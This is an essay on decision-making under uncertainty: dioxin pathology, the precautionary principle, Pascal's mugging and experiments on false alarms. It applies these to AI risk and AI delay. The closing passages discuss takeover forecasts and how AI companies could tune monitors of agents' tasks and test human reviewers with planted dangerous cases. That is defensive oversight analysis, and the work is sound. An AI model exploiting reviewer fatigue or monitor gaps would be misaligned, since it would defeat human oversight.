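Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives a practical example of the difficulty. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, or none. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer there was. Anyone judging a doubtful slide risks needless regulation if they call it cancerous and leaving people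 exposed to dioxin if they call it healthy. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

The pathologists have to make these choices before they have any probability to report, so Jeffrey's advice comes too late to help them. A researcher reading records of an AI model's behaviour has a similar problem when deciding whether a false answer was deception or a mistake.

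In Douglas's view, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they "cannot act in place of evidence", so scientists may not believe whatever is safest. This would rule out turning 4% into 12%. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She thinks they cannot avoid value judgements in practice.

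Jeffrey's advice works well for the final figure, but Douglas is right about the many small decisions behind it. Those decisions can lead to double counting. If pathologists call every doubtful slide cancerous to be safe, and a regulator who doesn't know this adds a safety margin, together they have counted the harm of missed cancers twice. The pathologists could prevent this by reporting that, say, ten rats clearly had tumours and six more were doubtful.

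### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The cost-loss rule assumes that a decision must be made now, but people can often wait and learn more. Suppose a company has a product that would bring benefits worth 10, with a 5% chance of causing irreversible harm of 100. Releasing it now is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average, which is better than abandoning it. The company could also spend a year on tests, which would reduce the benefits to 9. The table assumes that the tests never wrongly show that a safe product is harmful.

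| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Abandon the product | 0 |
| Release it now | 5 |
| Wait, with tests that catch 10% of real dangers | 4.5 |
| Wait, with tests that catch 50% | 6.3 |
| Wait, with tests that catch every danger | 8.6 |

The danger is too unlikely to justify abandoning the product, but delaying it for a year is worthwhile if the tests would catch more than about 22% of real dangers. If the harm were reversible, the company could release the product at once and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

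David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, lists irreversibility and the time needed to learn more among the criteria for precautionary action. A company that tests before release can use that time to learn while nobody is exposed, but when a government waits for stronger evidence against something already on sale, as Britain did with asbestos, the harm builds up in the meantime.

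Storing the swine flu vaccine would have kept most of the protection and postponed the riskier step of vaccinating people, provided that news of a pandemic came in time. Similarly, the value of Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new AI model helps to build the next one depends on what researchers can find out in that time. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are a reason to improve the tests as well as to lengthen the wait.

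### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero, so a large enough loss seems to justify any precaution. The thought experiment Pascal's mugging shows how this can go wrong. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. The passer-by thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however small a probability the passer-by gives the promise, the stranger can increase the number of lives until the rule favours handing over the wallet.

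The same arithmetic can seem sensible when the numbers are less extreme. Jeffrey finds it in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies a life of faith, and in Socrates' defence of seeking knowledge that may be unobtainable. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort wasted by a failed search, searching is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds about one in 1,000.

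One answer to the mugger is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows, perhaps quickly enough to cancel the larger reward. Another is to ignore probabilities below some minimum. But any minimum is arbitrary, and a danger just below it would get no weight however terrible it was. In practice, nobody can estimate such small probabilities. At €1 million per life, the value Gee and Greenberg used for asbestos deaths, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of €8,000 trillion. A precaution that cost €1 billion and removed the whole risk would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 8 million. No forecaster can distinguish that probability from one in 80 million, and the precaution might itself have a one in 8 million chance of causing a catastrophe.

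Whether warnings about AI are a kind of Pascal's mugging depends on the probability. The 15% chance that Christiano gives to a catastrophic loss of control within three years is not tiny, and neither is the 0.38% chance (about one in 260) that superforecasters give to extinction from AI by 2100. People wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks. But the same superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, and for anyone who shares that view, the Pascal's mugging objection has some force against costly emergency measures.

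### When caution is dangerous too

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. In its weak form, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, calls for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

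Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The principle would forbid selling a new drug, because it might have side effects, and also forbid withholding it, because patients might die without it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They weigh losses more heavily than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is safe and technology dangerous. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid building a system that might kill everyone and also forbid delaying one that might cure cancer.

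Daniel Steel defends the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, but he takes this objection seriously and rejects several common replies to it. For example, requiring a minimum level of evidence for a danger doesn't help if the dangers of the precaution also meet it. His own answer is proportionality, which, according to a review of the book, has two parts. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions to more costly ones.

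A version of the precautionary principle that restricts anything that could plausibly kill a million people might rule out both advanced AI and a long delay, and so fail the test of consistency. A version that restricts only what could plausibly kill everyone would rule out AI but allow the delay, unless the delay could also lead to extinction, perhaps by leaving people defenceless against an engineered plague. If six months of testing would do as much good as a ten-year ban, the test of efficiency favours the testing. Steel's answer makes the principle usable, but the result depends heavily on which level of harm someone chooses, and that choice must be justified separately.

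Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, would choose the option with the least bad worst case only when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe, it costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel replies that such decisions are easy even without this rule. A pause in AI development would fail at least two of the four conditions, because it would be expensive and might not work.

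In 2006 Martin Peterson offered a proof that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017) disputes the proof in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* relaxes Peterson's assumptions to allow for cases in which people can't compare how likely two outcomes are or how much they matter.

Gee avoids Sunstein's objection more simply, by using a definition that requires governments to weigh the pros and cons of both action and inaction and to decide case by case how strong the evidence must be. People buy fire insurance against a low risk, for example, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Gee quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who wrote in 1965 that slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, but that only very strong evidence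 would justify making people give up cigarettes or fatty food. Gee's definition is much like the cost-loss rule without the numbers. It lacks the automatic prohibition that made the strong principle distinctive.

Rough numbers show that whether a delay to AI would save lives overall depends heavily on the benefits it would postpone. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected about 1.15 million fewer deaths from three infectious diseases in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Suppose a delay would lead to a million deaths in total, or 40 million on a much more hopeful view of AI. The table uses the 2022 tournament's estimates of the risk that 8 billion people die, and shows how much of that risk a delay would have to remove to prevent more deaths than it caused.

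| Lives the delay would cost | If the risk is 0.38% (superforecasters) | If the risk is 3% (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.3% of the risk | 0.4% of the risk |
| 40 million | More than all of it, so delay is never worthwhile | 17% of the risk |

With the smaller cost, even the superforecasters' low estimate would justify a delay that made AI only slightly safer. The superforecasters should oppose any delay if the larger cost applies, but the experts should still support one that removed at least a sixth of the risk. Counting future generations, as Parfit did, would make extinction a far greater loss and favour any delay that reduces the risk. But a delay could increase the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The fraction e would then be negative, and no probability of catastrophe would justify that delay as a precaution.

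## Does giving extra weight to costly errors improve decisions in practice?

The cost-loss rule describes how someone who calculated carefully would decide. In practice, people have to apply it in their heads, often with earlier alarms in mind and using forecasts that someone has already adjusted. Economists, psychologists and meteorologists have studied how well people do this, mostly in decisions involving small sums of money and bad weather.

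### Do people weigh errors by their cost?

Ugarov and colleagues tested 207 people, most of them students, at the University of Arkansas. Each started with $25 and would lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection. Buying protection therefore lowers the average cost only when the chance of a black ball is above 25%. When participants knew only the probability, they came fairly close to following this rule, with 13% buying protection at a probability of 10% and 70% at 30%.

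Participants did worse with warnings. In later rounds, they got a hint about the ball from a cartoon gremlin picked at random from a group. Some gremlins were honest, some always answered "black", which produced false alarms, and some always answered "white", which produced misses. Participants could see how many of each kind were in the group. In the last task, they stated how much they would pay for a hint.

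A false alarm wastes $5, while a miss costs $15 more than a timely purchase of protection. But when black balls are rare, there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss. The table shows how much less a hint should be worth if it gives a false alarm in ten more of every 100 safe cases, or misses ten more of every 100 dangerous ones.

| Chance of a black ball | Loss in value from more false alarms | Loss in value from more misses |
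|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 cents | 15 cents |
| 20% | 40 cents | 30 cents |
| 30% | 35 cents | 45 cents |
| 50% | 25 cents | 75 cents |

Participants lowered their offers for hints by nearly the same amount for missed black balls as for false alarms, whatever the chance of a black ball. When that chance was 10 or 20%, they offered about 60 cents too much for hints that never missed a black ball but often gave false alarms.

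Ugarov and colleagues considered several explanations, including dislike of risk, and concluded that many participants counted the dishonest gremlins without considering which way they would err. Asked how they had decided, 70 of 206 participants mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins. Participants' choices also support this conclusion. If a group contains only honest gremlins and ones that always answer "black", the answer "white" must come from an honest gremlin, so the ball is certainly white. Yet 28% of participants bought protection after hearing "white" from such a group, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest.

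People who ignore the difference between errors can therefore be too tolerant of false alarms about rare dangers, at least when choosing an alarm. They may become less tolerant after living with the alarm for a year.

Few people seem to calculate how likely a loss must be to justify a precaution, even when they have the numbers. The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked students to manage an imaginary road-maintenance company and decide each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and the penalty for leaving an icy road unsalted was $6,000, so salting was worthwhile above a 17% chance of freezing. Of 155 students who saw the probability, only two described comparing the cost with the penalty. Those who gave a probability threshold for salting put it at around 30% on average, which would leave many roads unsalted when salting was worthwhile.

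The stakes can also affect the probability people report. In 2009 Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn showed people an unambiguous picture of how likely a bad event was and asked them to estimate its probability. People gave higher estimates when the event was extremely bad than when it was more neutral, but only if the event was one they could control. The researchers attributed this to caution, because a person who is unsure of the exact figure may prefer to err in the direction that would do less harm.

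Giving extra weight to costly errors when making an estimate makes sense if the estimate alone determines the action, but it counts the severity of those errors twice if the listener also lowers the threshold for acting.

### Forecasts shaded towards the safer error

Professional forecasters may do something similar. In 2008 the economist Carlos Capistrán examined the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. They were too low on average from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too high from then until 1998. Forecasters who wanted only to be accurate should have noticed such lasting errors and corrected them. Capistrán showed that the errors would be rational if the Fed had considered too much inflation worse than too little after 1979, and the reverse before then.

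The forecasters may simply have been slow to learn. Inflation rose for much of the 1970s and fell for much of the following two decades, so forecasters who were slow to accept either change would have made the same errors. Capistrán inferred the bank's view of the costs from the forecasts themselves, which makes it hard to tell caution from slow learning.

His analysis also doesn't show that biased forecasts led to better policy. Inflation fell under Volcker after the bank raised interest rates very sharply. Officials who feared inflation could have raised rates just as sharply with an unbiased forecast, by acting at a lower probability of high inflation.

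Rain forecasts are easier to check. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim, also in 2008, compared 14 months of forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, with the weather at 42 places. For the next few days, most of its mid-range probabilities of rain were accurate, but its low ones were too high. According to the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), it rained only about 5% of the time when the channel gave a 20% chance. Silver attributes this to viewers resenting unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine.

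If the true chance of rain is 5% but the forecast is 20%, the exaggeration changes the decision only for people whose cost-loss ratio (the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent) is between 5% and 20%, and it makes them worse off. For example, a market stallholder who pays $10 to cover goods worth $100 avoids an average loss of only $5.

Exaggerated forecasts might help people who act too late. A student who waits for a 30% chance of ice, when 17% is enough, would make a better choice if someone told him that a 20% chance was 35%, because the exaggeration would offset his high threshold. But a broadcaster sends the same figure to everyone and doesn't know who needs the correction. Regular viewers may also learn that a forecast of 20% means a 5% chance, in which case the exaggeration achieves nothing. The channel probably had the most to gain, because it would face fewer complaints.

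### Do false alarms stop people from responding?

Exaggerated forecasts and low thresholds both cause more false alarms. If false alarms made people ignore later warnings, they could do more harm than the extra caution prevents. Needless evacuations before Hurricane Bertha did not have this effect, but researchers can study many more false alarms for tornadoes, since about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false.

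The best-known evidence for a cry-wolf effect is Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher, other things being equal. But casualty records don't show how people responded to the warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the records don't capture.

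Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people soon after 17 episodes of severe weather and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%.

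This supports Simmons and Sutter, but it is unclear how the effect would work. If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, people should notice them. Yet residents' impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did, and had no clear relationship to the actual ratio after controlling for other factors. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. People may learn from experience without being able to describe what they have learned, or something else about these counties may explain the result. The survey's response rate was also only 11%.

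Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no evidence that false alarms made them less likely to act on tornado warnings. On average, about 87% of the warnings in their counties were false alarms, but they guessed 39%. Neither the actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on one. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

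That last result may arise because people who shelter at every warning have more occasions to notice that no tornado came, not necessarily because false alarms encourage people to take shelter. The lack of any effect from the true ratio is also weak evidence. A typical county had only about a dozen warnings in five years, which makes its ratio a crude measure, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning had been false.

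The survey respondents also expected to feel much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. If they predicted their feelings correctly, they differ from the villagers in Aesop's "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", who were responding to a boy who lied.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who gets the false alarms. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) put 2,000 British residents through ten imaginary seasons of uncertain weather. Participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all in an extreme season unless they had bought protection. Each season they saw a forecast, which included a warning if the stated risk was 60% or more, and said how much they would pay for protection.

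For nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts. A second group's forecasts often put the risk at 60 to 85% when it was actually 15 to 40%, so nearly half its seasons had a false alarm. A third group's forecasts often understated the risk, and nearly half its seasons had a miss. Everyone then received an accurate forecast for the tenth season. The table shows the average number of points participants offered for protection that season.

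| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Offer after a warning | Offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to misses | 349 | 202 |

People who had seen many false alarms offered about 8% less for protection after a warning than those who had seen accurate forecasts. The effect was small but lasting, since false alarms in the first three seasons mattered about as much as those in the last three. Events that forecasters missed made people spend more on protection, with or without a warning. A forecaster who stays quiet to avoid false alarms can therefore also lose people's trust, and those people may pay for protection they don't need.

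The experiment also tests exaggeration, because about half the forecasts shown to the false-alarm group inflated the risk. In Roulston and Smith's simple model, nobody responds once half of all warnings are false. About 58% of the false-alarm group's warnings were false, compared with about 25% in the accurate group, yet people still offered 92% as much as the accurate group did. This suggests that the model is much too pessimistic, in which case forecasters have less reason to raise their thresholds far above the cost-loss ratio.

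The effect is small, which helps explain why studies disagree. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, students again decided whether to salt roads, now with advice from a computer. The computer recommended salt when the chance of freezing exceeded 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. With about 40 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would detect an effect as small as the British one only about one time in seven. The share of recommendations that proved unnecessary also varied little across the thresholds, from 53 to 68%.

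The kind of false alarm may matter too. Bertha struck the neighbouring state, so the evacuees could see that there was good reason for the warning. A family that hears a siren and then sees nothing happen has no such evidence. Trainor and colleagues found that people disagree on what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable forecast that did not come true, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given.

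### Moving the threshold or improving the forecast

When a warning reaches millions of people, deaths can rise even if past false alarms make people only slightly less likely to respond. But raising the threshold for issuing warnings also leads to deaths, because forecasters miss more events and give people less notice. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning time had effects of about equal size on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading false alarms against warning time.

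The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters later raised the threshold anyway, which reduced false alarms but made them more likely to miss a tornado and left residents less time to take cover. Kevin Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his earlier estimates suggest that the net effect on casualties should be small.

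More precise warnings can reduce false alarms without adding misses. Until 2007 the Weather Service issued tornado warnings for whole counties, even though most of the area warned was a safe distance from the storm. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million hours a year under these warnings, worth $2.7 billion. The true cost was probably lower, because not everyone stops work during a warning. In October 2007 the service began to draw warning areas around the storm itself, which was expected to save over 160 million of those hours a year.

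### Does it help to state the probability?

In the road-salting experiment, telling students the probability of freezing helped more than changing the threshold for the computer's advice. The cost-loss ratio was 20%, and students whose computer used that as its threshold made choices with an average expected cost of $1,050 a night. Raising the threshold to 30% reduced this to $1,033, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability of freezing to the advice reduced it to $991, and students followed the advice more often. Following the 20% rule perfectly would have cost $920.

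Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that participants in the British experiment also offered more when the stated risk was higher, even after many false alarms. The stated risk generally had a larger effect on offers than the record of past errors did. But participants who had experienced many misses gave less weight to the exact probability once they saw a warning, so they tended to overspend on the less likely dangers.

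A recommendation without a probability hides the uncertainty, so it looks like a mistake when nothing happens. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students choose 100 times between paying a fixed cost and risking the loss of 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for some students and 75 for others. All of them knew that the loss would happen half the time on average, so without a forecast it made sense to pay 25 tokens but not 75. Some students also received the probability of a loss for each round, some received advice on what to do, and some received both.

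Advice was better at keeping students to the choice that made sense without a forecast, while probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when they should. The cry-wolf effect was stronger for advice, which may explain the difference. Giving students both provided most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up experiment, explaining how the advice was worked out did little to make up for leaving out the probability. Buying expensive protection against a danger that people usually ignore is a departure from habit, so these results favour stating the probability when the aim is to encourage such protection.

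Probabilities can also reassure people too much. In Joslyn and LeClerc's earlier experiment, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17%. Yet when the chance was between 17 and 23%, students shown the probability salted less often than students shown only a temperature, perhaps because 20% sounded too small. When the students also received advice, those shown probabilities no longer made this mistake significantly more often than the others. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe therefore has reason to say what should be done and how likely catastrophe must be to justify it, because some listeners will otherwise hear only that it probably won't happen.

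### Agencies blamed for the last mistake

Another problem for institutions is that other people decide which of their errors to punish. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the warning signs. In October 2002 the same agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles, and critics blamed the agencies for drawing connections that the evidence did not support.

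An agency attacked for missing a threat may lower its threshold for raising an alarm, then raise it again after the next scandal. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers called this "accountability ping-pong" in 2011. The agency can change its threshold at once, but it may need years to find better sources. Suppose it examines 1,000 possible plots, of which 20 are real. With a strict threshold, it catches ten of them and raises 49 false alarms. With a looser threshold and the same evidence, it might catch 17 and raise about 250 false alarms. Whether catching seven more plots justifies about 200 more false alarms depends on how much harm each missed plot and each false alarm does. Critics who look only at the latest scandal don't have to make that comparison.

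It is much harder to show that blame for September 11 caused the error over Iraq. The agencies had also missed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced before the Gulf War of 1991, so they had another reason to fear underestimating Iraq's weapons. Iraq had obstructed inspectors, and some officials clearly wanted to hear that the weapons existed. The two failures show that an agency can be blamed for opposite errors within a few years, but they don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the error over Iraq.

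Tetlock and Mellers proposed that agencies separate judgements of probability from judgements of value. Analysts would give numerical probabilities and be scored on their accuracy over many forecasts. Elected leaders would decide which error they feared more. A president who feared another attack could then act on a 10% chance, without anyone pressing the analysts to call it 50%. This is close to Jeffrey's advice to scientists, but it adds a way to check how accurate the probabilities are.

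### The forecaster's dilemma

Scores that give extra weight to costly errors help only if they cover every forecast. In public discussion, people tend to judge forecasters after a disaster by asking who predicted it. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017) that judging forecasters this way discredits skilled ones and rewards those who exaggerate.

Suppose a disaster follows 50 of 1,000 warning signs, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. An honest forecaster always gives a probability of 5%, and an alarmist always gives 90%. The table uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the disaster happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

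| Forecaster | Score on the 50 disasters | Score on all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, always 5% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Alarmist, always 90% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Honest forecasters are more accurate than alarmists over the full record, but they look complacent after each disaster, when alarmists seem prescient. A forecaster who knows that only disasters will attract attention therefore faces a dilemma between accuracy and reputation.

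Judges can still give extra weight to extreme events without creating this incentive. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that emphasise the extreme part of every forecast, whatever happens afterwards. For example, judges could ask each day how likely a storm was to exceed a dangerous wind speed and score the answer on calm days as well as stormy ones, so the 950 false alarms would count against the alarmist.

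Discussions of who was right about AI can easily make the same mistake of counting only the advances that happened. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts clearly beat superforecasters on a list of things AI went on to achieve, but anyone who had expected every imaginable advance would have beaten both. A fair test must also include predicted advances that did not happen.

### Dangers that may happen only once

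None of these experiments concerned AI, and almost all of them depended on participants making the same kind of choice many times. Participants could soon tell from the weather whether a forecast was any good. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain for each of 60 days and it rains on only three of them, that result is about 280 times as likely under a true rate of 5% as under one of 20%.

A forecast of AI takeover gets no such check. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 5% a year and another at 1%. The chance of ten years without a takeover is 60% if the first is right and 90% if the second is, so a decade without one would favour the lower figure by only about 1.5 to 1. A takeover would favour the higher figure, but perhaps too late for anyone to use the information. Exaggerated and complacent forecasts could therefore both go uncorrected for a long time.

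This makes it more important to keep the stakes from influencing the probability estimate. Viewers can eventually correct for bias in rain forecasts, but nobody could do that for an inflated or deflated estimate of the probability of extinction.

The findings on false alarms apply less well to AI. Weather warnings come from one agency, and the response is familiar and lasts hours. Warnings about AI come from many people with different records, some of whom ask for years of slower development. People may also disagree for years about whether an AI warning was false, whereas everyone can see that a tornado did not come. The small cry-wolf effect in the British experiment is some reason to doubt that an early alarm like the one over GPT-2 stops people from heeding later ones. But a costly pause that seemed needless afterwards might do much more to discredit later warnings.

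The British participants who had suffered misses bought more protection in the next season. An AI accident that killed 50 people might similarly lead governments to take more precautions, but after an AI takeover they may have no chance to do so.

The evidence applies most directly to routine alarms inside AI companies. Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks done by AI agents, ten of them dangerous, and flags nine of those along with 1% of the safe ones. Staff would receive about 10,000 alerts, and about one in 1,100 would be real. Reviewing them all at $5 each would cost about $50,000, which is worthwhile if each dangerous task caught prevents more than about $5,600 of damage. But a reviewer may stop looking closely after hundreds of harmless alerts.

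An AI company can measure how reviewers respond to alerts by planting known cases of dangerous behaviour among them, much as airport scanners sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon to see whether the operator notices. The company could then compare reviewers who see a probability with those who see only a flag, and try different thresholds, before a real emergency.
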